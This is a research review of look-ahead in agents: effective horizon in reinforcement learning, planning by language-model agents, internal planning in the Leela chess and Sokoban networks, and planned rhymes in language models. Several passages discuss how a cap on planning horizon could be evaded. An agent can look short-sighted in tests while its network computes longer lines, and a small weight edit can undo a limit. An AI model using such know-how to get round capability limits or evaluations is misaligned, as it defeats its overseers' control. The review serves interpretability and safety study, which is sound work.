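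The formula fails clearly on a 15-second version of Pong. It predicts about 5 billion steps of training, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn once how to hit the ball and reuse that skill in every rally, whereas GORP learns each time step from scratch.

### Adding chance

GORP depends on an agent being able to return to the same state and try again, which is possible in a deterministic game. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed that advantage in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. One step of look-ahead on the value of random play was still enough in more than half of the 155 environments, although the researchers now required only 95% of the best possible score.

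They replaced the rollout count in the formula with a term for how close the choices are:

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)).

Here Δ_k is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best at depth k, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gap is squared because telling apart two averages that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² samples. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the term adds 2 to the depth.

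A new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to estimate the value of random play and then looks at most five steps ahead. It solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. A learner that looks at most five steps ahead can therefore do much of what standard algorithms do on these benchmarks. But SQIRL still counts rewards to the end of the episode, and it differs from PPO in many other ways, so the 27-environment gap between them does not show how much a five-step limit reduces performance.

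### Making a task need less look-ahead

A designer can also change the task through reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress towards the goal. If the robot earns 0.25 for each right turn in an unbroken run from the first junction, instead of 1 at the end, the best route stays the same but the effective horizon falls from 3 to 1. A good starting policy also helps. If the rollouts turn right three times out of four instead of half the time, one step of look-ahead with two rollouts is enough, and the effective horizon falls to 2.

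Laidlaw and colleagues tested reward shaping on 77 modified versions of the MiniGrid puzzles that added rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The correlation between their formula's predicted change in training time and the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The direction of the effect is clear enough, but these numbers are not a sound basis for deciding how far a horizon can safely shrink.

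In both cases the foresight comes from outside the agent, as it did for the robot planners that received subgoals from an expert. Somebody has to know that open doors are useful, or supply a policy that already plays reasonably well. MONA, a training method that rewards actions according to an overseer's forecasts, has a similar requirement.

### Long tasks for language-model agents

The evidence for language-model agents is less exact, because nobody can tabulate every state of a web browser or a database. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions an optimal policy needs to finish it. In their example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks in stages and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length,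 which was shorter for web and robot tasks than for operating-system and database tasks.

Much of this may have little to do with look-ahead. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 50 steps in a row only 36% of the time, no matter how far ahead it looks. For web and robot tasks, the researchers favoured combining several independent tasks, which adds steps without requiring much more foresight. Planning errors and forgetting an earlier instruction were both common causes of failure.

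A better test keeps the task fixed and changes only how the agent plans. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues ran such a test in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (May 2026), using about 3,000 questions that models answered by calling search and database tools. One question was whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. In one condition, the model wrote all its tool calls before running any, and made a new plan only if a call failed. In the other, it wrote one call, read the result and then wrote the next.

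Making a full plan and planning one step at a time scored within four percentage points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons across four models and five question sets. Full plans generally used a third to half as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Questions with longer chains of dependent calls were harder under both methods, and planning one step at a time gave no consistent advantage on them. The largest gaps came from Gemini 3 Flash, which did 15 and 17 points worse one step at a time on two of the question sets. It often repeated a failed call word for word. On one of those sets, it repeated a call in 29% of questions when working one step at a time and in 2% with full plans. In the third exception, Qwen3 did ten points better one step at a time on sets of combined questions.

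Otani and colleagues use "planning horizon" to mean the number of steps a model plans before acting, but this number measures how many steps the model commits to in advance rather than how far ahead it looks. A model that writes one call at a time may have worked out the whole sequence first, and may do so again at every step. A rule against writing multi-step plans would have reduced accuracy only slightly on these questions, but it might not have shortened the models' look-ahead.

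### When the first step is hard to take back

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found a much larger cost in January. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins two things, such as a film and its director. Each agent received a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link:

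| Method | Correct answers on the hardest question set | First step into a trap | Recovery after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the link that scores best now | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keep the eight best partial routes (beam search) | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Look two steps ahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Tree search with three-step simulations | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

A trap is a link that scores well immediately but leads away from the answer. When the researchers forced every method to start with a correct link, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced every method to start with a trap, all of them failed. So most of the benefit of looking ahead came from choosing the first link.

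They also proved that, in the worst case, an agent that always looks k steps ahead in an episode of T steps loses at least ⌊(T−1)/(k+1)⌋ times the largest single reward, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 100 steps, this is 33 such rewards at a depth of two and 9 at a depth of nine. The proof places every reward one step beyond the agent's view, so that good and bad actions look identical, and breaks ties in favour of the bad one. Rollouts to the end of the episode would reveal the difference.

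The two 2026 comparisons seem to conflict, and the questions don't explain why, because both used the WebQSP and GrailQA question sets. One difference is that "step by step" in the January study means taking the link with the best immediate score, which is short-sighted by design, while Otani and colleagues let the model choose each call with the whole question in view. The January study also used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which date from 2024, before models that reason at length were common.

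The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. In the tool-calling tasks, the wording of a question largely reveals the plan, a failed call produces an error message, and the agent can try again. In the graph, a wrong link can look sensible, and the agents that chose by immediate score recovered from only about one in twenty of their first errors. A cap on look-ahead is probably acceptable for looking things up, but much less so for work such as deleting files or signing contracts.

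Even there, a cap on explicit search may limit agents less than it seems to. Wang, Wu and colleagues also report results on simulated household tasks, where some early mistakes are irreversible. Adding their tree search to a standard agent raised its success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without explicit search, presumably because it had learned during training which early actions lead to success later.

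## Look-ahead inside game-playing networks: chess and Sokoban

An agent that does well without a search program, as the trained household agent did, may have learned good reactions to familiar situations, or its network may compute later moves internally. Its performance alone rarely shows which. Researchers have looked inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In both games, they found that the network represents later moves and that these representations affect its current move. They could also estimate how far ahead the represented moves were.

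### Leela without its search program

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine with two parts. A neural network gives every legal move a probability, and a search program uses those probabilities to decide which continuations to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. A bot that plays this way, with a slightly smaller network, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

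Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version. Such training can reward look-ahead even though it scores one move at a time, as can training on the games of strong players.

The network is unusually easy to inspect because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates these numbers, and components called attention heads copy information between squares. If the network represents a future move, an obvious place to look for it is in the numbers for the square where the piece will land.

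Jenner and colleagues needed positions that probably required look-ahead and had a known best continuation. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and an annotated best line for both sides. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves in that line more than a 10% probability, since rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela gave any of the player's moves less than a 50% probability, or in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

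In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Chess players call a move by one side a half-move, so the rook's move is the third half-move. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether h4 already plays a role in the network's computation while it is choosing the knight move.

### Tampering with the third half-move

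For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The change had to spoil the winning move for Leela while hardly affecting the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, but in one layer they replaced the numbers on one square with those from the altered position.

When they did this in layer 10 to the square where the third half-move lands, the log odds of the right move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. (The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the move's probability.) Doing the same to the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle (excluding the altered square and the one where the first half-move lands) lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

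The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the landing square of the third half-move in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first half-move in the last layers. Information about the third half-move therefore seems to travel to the landing square of the first.

Jenner and colleagues traced part of this route to one attention head in the twelfth layer. A single number, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, sets how much that head copies from the third half-move's square to the first's. Changing it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Changing the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

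Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. In a knight head, each square mainly exchanges information with squares a knight's move away. The researchers found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, out of 360. When the third half-move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the rook's landing square. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses information about both where the rook would go and what it would do after it arrives.

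Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third half-move. Its accuracy after layer 12 was 92%, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because the puzzles are forcing. If the opponent had several good replies, there would often be no single third half-move to predict.

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first half-move, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has offered. All the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the single attention number mattered less than the head's other 4,095 combined. The experiments are good evidence that Leela's network can look ahead to its own next move, but they don't show how often it does so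 in an ordinary game.

### How deep the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer lines and found look-ahead beyond the third half-move. Tampering with the landing square of the fifth half-move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. In puzzles seven half-moves long, a probe could sometimes identify the square of the last one, with accuracy that was low but better than on a random network. Cruz places the network's limit near seven half-moves, which are the player's present move and three more of their own, with the opponent's replies in between.

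How far ahead Leela's network looks depends on the position. The fifth half-move mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured the player's piece and the player then moved somewhere else, but hardly at all when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line at a time. In puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares of one often made the network choose the other. Giving a single figure for Leela's look-ahead depth leaves out the variation between positions. Such a figure also covers only the network, and the engine can explore further with its search program attached.

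### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even when a network looks ahead, the result does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tracked how Leela's top-ranked move changes from layer to layer by removing everything the later layers would add and recording the move the network would then choose. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

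Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions to see whether look-ahead fails in them. The landing square of the third half-move was again unusually important in the middle and later layers. A probe correctly predicted the third half-move up to 79% of the time, against 90% in the solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the right move ended with a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the same attention number as before lowered it to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still worked and favoured the right move, but other influences outweighed it.

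The main reason the network forgets these solutions seems to be a learned preference for safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of these puzzles that output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The researchers found that late layers gave more weight than earlier ones to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

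To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers shifted the network's activity near the end so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4% at the best setting, with 519 gained and 129 lost. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than restore forgotten answers. It also leads the network to choose bolder moves, which tend to be right in puzzles. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first just before the last processing step, which supports the view that something late in the network overrides it.

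Training on the forgotten puzzles would have pushed the network toward the right move. Leela's training procedure teaches the network to match the visit counts from a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. But the positions had probably never come up in training. A preference for safety presumably works well in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where it is wrong.

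These results show that a network can compute a later move without choosing the line that leads to it. In the example, the later move raised the right move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8%, which was not enough for Leela to choose it. An inspector who used only a probe would find the later moves in the network and might wrongly expect Leela to play the sacrifice, while one who only watched Leela play would think it had not found the mate in two. The second mistake is more worrying for anyone trying to limit a planning horizon, because an agent can look short-sighted in tests while its network already computes the longer line, and a small change to the network's activity may be enough to make the agent act on that line.

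### A network trained to push boxes

Some look-ahead is perhaps unsurprising in Leela, which learned from the results of a search program. The Sokoban network was trained without a search program to learn from. In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible.

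*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 grid. The network updates all three layers three times before each action. Its design includes no planning algorithm and no model of the game's rules.

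The researchers trained the agent by trial and error for 250 million steps. It earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.01 at every step. The discount factor γ was 0.97, which gives an effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), of about 33 steps. The reward of 10 for finishing is worth about 2.2 from 50 steps away, more than the 1 for pushing a box onto a target now. Training therefore favoured an agent that gave up a quick point if taking it would make the level unsolvable. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

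### A map of the future instead of a schedule

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network stores its plan as a map. For each square, the map would record the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each entry would be up, down, left, right or never. To get the correct entries, the researchers recorded what the agent did as it played each level to the end. They then trained simple probes to predict these entries from the network's memory at every step, including the first.

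Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one memory layer holds for its square. In the second layer, the probes for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. A probe given only what was on the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, the scores from the board alone rose to about 0.4, still far below those from the memory. The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

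The team also tested whether the network stores a list of timed actions, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes to predict the agent's action from one to ten steps ahead. These probes were given a whole memory layer at once and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes given just the board. If the network has such a list, it is not in a form that a simple probe can decode.

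The map shows where boxes will go but not directly when, so the agent's horizon is more naturally measured in squares along a route than in time steps. A failed probe may mean only that the researcher looked for the plan in the wrong form. A researcher who had tried only the timed list would have found almost nothing and might have concluded that the agent did not plan far ahead.

### Rewriting the route

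Bush and colleagues edited the map to test whether it guides the agent. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A trained probe contains a pattern of 32 numbers for each possible map entry. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

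| What the researchers edited | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, with the probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own path, with random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, with the probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, with random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely between random patterns, so the gap for box routes in the first layer is less convincing than the other gaps. The box-route gap in the third layer is hard to explain unless the agent follows the map.

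The map also changes when the level changes. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows shifted to a new route within a few steps. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, the network sometimes updated its plan and sometimes kept the old one. The researchers suspect the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

### More time, longer look-ahead

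This network can usually plan further ahead when it has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of updates. The map became steadily more accurate over those rounds.

They then built levels that punish short-sighted play. The agent starts beside a box, and the box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The researchers counted how many steps of waiting the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels at each corridor length:

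| Corridor length | Steps of waiting needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The agent needed one more step for every four extra squares. The arrows in the memory suggest that this is because the network extends its plan backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changes only once the plan reaches the entrance. In a larger set of similar levels, the agent solved none without waiting. When the researchers wrote the missing entrance arrow into the agent's memory, it could solve levels that it otherwise failed, without any extra time.

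Without the wait, this agent acts like a myopic agent in the long corridors, taking the point and making the level unsolvable. With the same weights and three more steps before it must act, it often avoids this mistake. Its measured planning horizon therefore depends on how long it has before acting.

An agent may also give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, cite earlier work showing that a network of this type often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pause. Limiting the computation per step would not necessarily limit the look-ahead of an agent that can wait.

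### How the plan spreads across the board

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how these plans grow. They studied another network with the same design, trained for two billion steps on 10×10 boards whose outer squares are always walls. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call path channels, store parts of the plan. In a box-right channel, for example, high activity on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Once they had identified these channels, they could read the plan without a probe.

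Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others roughly steps 10 to 50, so the memory contains some information about timing. This separation helps when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, because the later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one.

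Plans grow through small grids of weights called kernels. A kernel computes the new activity on a square from the old activity on that square and its neighbours, and the network uses the same kernel everywhere on the board. The process works as follows:

1. When a level begins, the network activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels copy this activity along the route, one square at a time. Some work forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. Weaker kernels let the route turn a corner.
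3. Walls produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase a path that leads nowhere, so that another can replace it.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested the third step by changing negative activity to positive where the network was about to abandon a path. In the long-term channels, this prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time.

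The mechanism also explains why the agent usually takes short routes. In training, each step reduced its reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels track this penalty. The network usually chooses the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. To test this, they wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

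### An edit that extends the horizon

On boards of the size used in training, the plan can usually extend as far as it needs to. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on a much larger level, 40 squares by 40, and found that activity in the path channels faded as the route grew. The plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed the level. Extra time lets a slowly growing plan reach this limit but not pass it, and the plan was still too short after 50 steps.

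They then multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. The activity travelled further before fading, and the agent solved the level. On a series of zigzag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15×15 to 25×25. The researchers had measured how far ahead the network could plan, and they increased that distance by editing its weights, without retraining it or changing its rewards.

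A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter so much. Suppose each square passes on 80% of its activity to the next. After ten squares, about 11% is left. Multiply the weights by 1.2 and each square passes on 96%, which leaves about 66% after ten squares and 20% after forty. Multiply them by 1.4 instead and each square passes on 112%, so the activity grows with distance. The real network is more complicated, but it did behave badly at 1.4. In one large level, the plan got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved the 40×40 level, but its detailed account gives 1.2.)

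The fading works like a discount factor applied to squares instead of time steps, but it is separate from the discount factor used in training. Changing it does not alter the agent's goal; the edited agent's plans reach farther, but it still pushes boxes onto targets.

The last part of the network accepts only 10×10 boards, so for larger ones the researchers replaced it with a small probe that turns the memory into an action. Its action matches the original's 77.9% of the time, so the probe could have caused some of the failures on large boards. But the researchers used the probe both before and after the edit, and the fading was visible in the memory itself.

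The experiment suggests that look-ahead depth can depend on an identifiable set of weights, so a developer could presumably shorten the plan by scaling them down. But the same kernels also maintain the memory and erase bad routes, so this might worsen play even on easy levels. Someone with access to the weights could undo the limit with one multiplication, and a test on small boards might not reveal the difference.

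### What researchers had to know beforehand

In both games, the researchers knew which later moves to expect before they looked for signs of them in the network. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved because, if it had followed another line, they would not have known which squares to examine. Sokoban involves no chance, so Bush and colleagues could let the agent finish each level and use its later moves as the correct answers. They could also build levels with known short and long routes. Without a known line of play, a researcher has nothing to train the probe on and can't tell which square to tamper with.

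The boards are also small, with 64 squares in play on each, and both networks store information about each square in a location specific to that square. Bush and colleagues expect that their method could work for other agents, but they warn that many networks lack this layout. Even in the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

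Researchers have neither advantage with most agents that companies want to use. For example, a software agent that chooses a database on Monday works from files and messages of any length, and nobody has annotated the best sequence of actions from that choice to Thursday.

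## Planned words and answers inside language models

In rhyming verse, as in chess puzzles, researchers know roughly what comes later. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", the second will probably end in "rabbit" or "habit", and a researcher can look for traces of those words before the model writes them. Researchers can run similar tests with puzzles that have a known answer, or with the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Several teams have used such tests to estimate how far ahead language models plan without writing the plan down.

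### Predicting one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, and its basic training scores it only on predicting the next token of existing text. This doesn't rule out planning, for the same reason that training on recorded chess games doesn't. People who write "an" usually already have the next noun in mind, so a model that works out the noun will predict the article better.

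Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, express this as a formula. The probability of the next token x after a text I is an average over every possible continuation s, weighted by how likely each continuation is:

P(x | I) = Σ P(x | s) · P(s | I), summed over all s.

Suppose the text "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" 80% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 20% of the time. A perfect predictor would give "an" a probability of 0.8, so it behaves as if it had considered whole continuations. But a network can get close to that probability by cruder means, such as learning that "an" often follows talk of financial records.

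Ordinary training may also reward planning less than it could. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model in training continues from the human text, regardless of what it predicted. If it wrongly expects "a", it still continues from the "an" in the text, so the mistake does little harm. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output must continue from its own wrong article, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

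### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that training a probe to predict a model's later tokens is not enough to show that the model plans. If a model is writing the series 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict the 8 while the model is writing 4. The current number determines all the later ones, so the model can continue the series without a plan.

Yan and colleagues' own experiment may have this problem. They asked two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to guess the heights of 60 random adults, one after another, and used the models' internal activity to predict the number eight tokens later. The predictions improved as each list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues conclude that planning gets stronger as a model's own text accumulates. But they had the models always choose the most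 likely next token, which can lead a model into a repeating pattern. A repeating list would be as predictable as 0, 2, 4.

A probe can also work out the answer itself. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a probe could read from a language model's activity what lay along a path the model had not taken. In one version, a probe that could identify the chosen option could find the right answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of small symbolic worlds. In both worlds of a pair, the model made the same choice and had identical internal representations of the two rejected options, but the rules differed on which of the two led onward. A probe given only the choice and those representations must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The actual probe had access to more than that but scored 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance. As in Sokoban,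 the information may have been in a form the probe could not detect.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

Causal interventions give stronger evidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained an auxiliary network to break the model's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Then they asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

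Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line also changed, since "like a starving" would not have suited "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had no effect at any token other than the line break.

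In this example the model had settled on candidates for a word seven words ahead. It may not always do so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, though their tool may have missed some.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a similar result when they repeated the carrot test in May 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model. They trained one copy of the model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the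 model's own activity. After this change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. The couplet had also been public for a year, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data, which would make "rabbit" easy to predict. Its presence there would not explain why an edit at the line break changes the ending, but a single famous couplet is little evidence of how often the model plans.

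### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea behind the rhyme experiment into two conditions, and they count a model as planning only if it meets both. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation causes the model to write a specific word or concept at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept.

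The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows how an answer can differ from a planned word. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it doesn't choose that word to prepare for the answer.

The tests covered five models from the open-weight Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun it had not yet written. All five usually got the more common article, "a", right. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

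The researchers then looked for features representing the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had previously got right. In cases the models had got wrong, raising the features to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help. The noun features seem to work through intermediate features that promote the article, because their effect was much smaller when the researchers froze all the other features. Smaller models therefore have the beginnings of the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

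This is a look-ahead of two tokens. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted a different one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were planning ahead.

The researchers mostly did not find backward planning. They removed the last word from both the edited and the original lines, then asked the model to fill it in while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme equally often in both, which suggests that the edited lines did not prepare for it any better. Features inside the network suggest that this is because the ending has little influence on how the model starts the second line, and the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line only near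 the end.

The researchers also activated features that promote one particular word while the models continued simple stories. Larger models more often built a fitting phrase around the word, such as "in the night", but such phrases appeared in few outputs. Planning improved with size on most of these tests, yet even models with 14 billion parameters rarely planned several tokens ahead.

### A disagreement about small models

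In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about planning after testing 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token at the end of a couplet's first line. In one couplet, this changed Gemma2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

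Maar and colleagues then gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the edit led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. They interpret this as backward planning, which they found in every model, although it was weaker in small ones. The same kind of edit at the end of a question also changed whether models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

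Both teams tested Qwen models, so the difference probably lies in the methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the final test. This could produce the rhyme even in a line that didn't suit it, which would hide some preparation. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many. The test by Maar and colleagues counts any wording that makes the rhyme more likely, so a model that chooses "in a golden" just before "light" passes by looking only a few words ahead. The two results are compatible if most of these models prepare a phrase but rarely a whole line.

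### Where the plan sits

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (May 2026) compared the information probes can read from language models with the information the models use. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, and this signal grew with model size in all three families.

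They then used patching, the kind of swap between runs that had revealed look-ahead in Leela. One first line ended in "fright" and its partner in "fear", for instance, so a successful swap made the model rhyme with "fear". The table gives the share of completions that took the substitute rhyme when the researchers replaced every layer at once:

| Model | Swap at the last word of the first line | Swap at the line break |
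|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break to produce the rhyme. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the influence on the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Probes could also predict the coming rhyme from the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but those models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself.

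Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks the mechanism. Maar and colleagues also tested the older Gemma 2 family and found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is far too large to be due to sampling.

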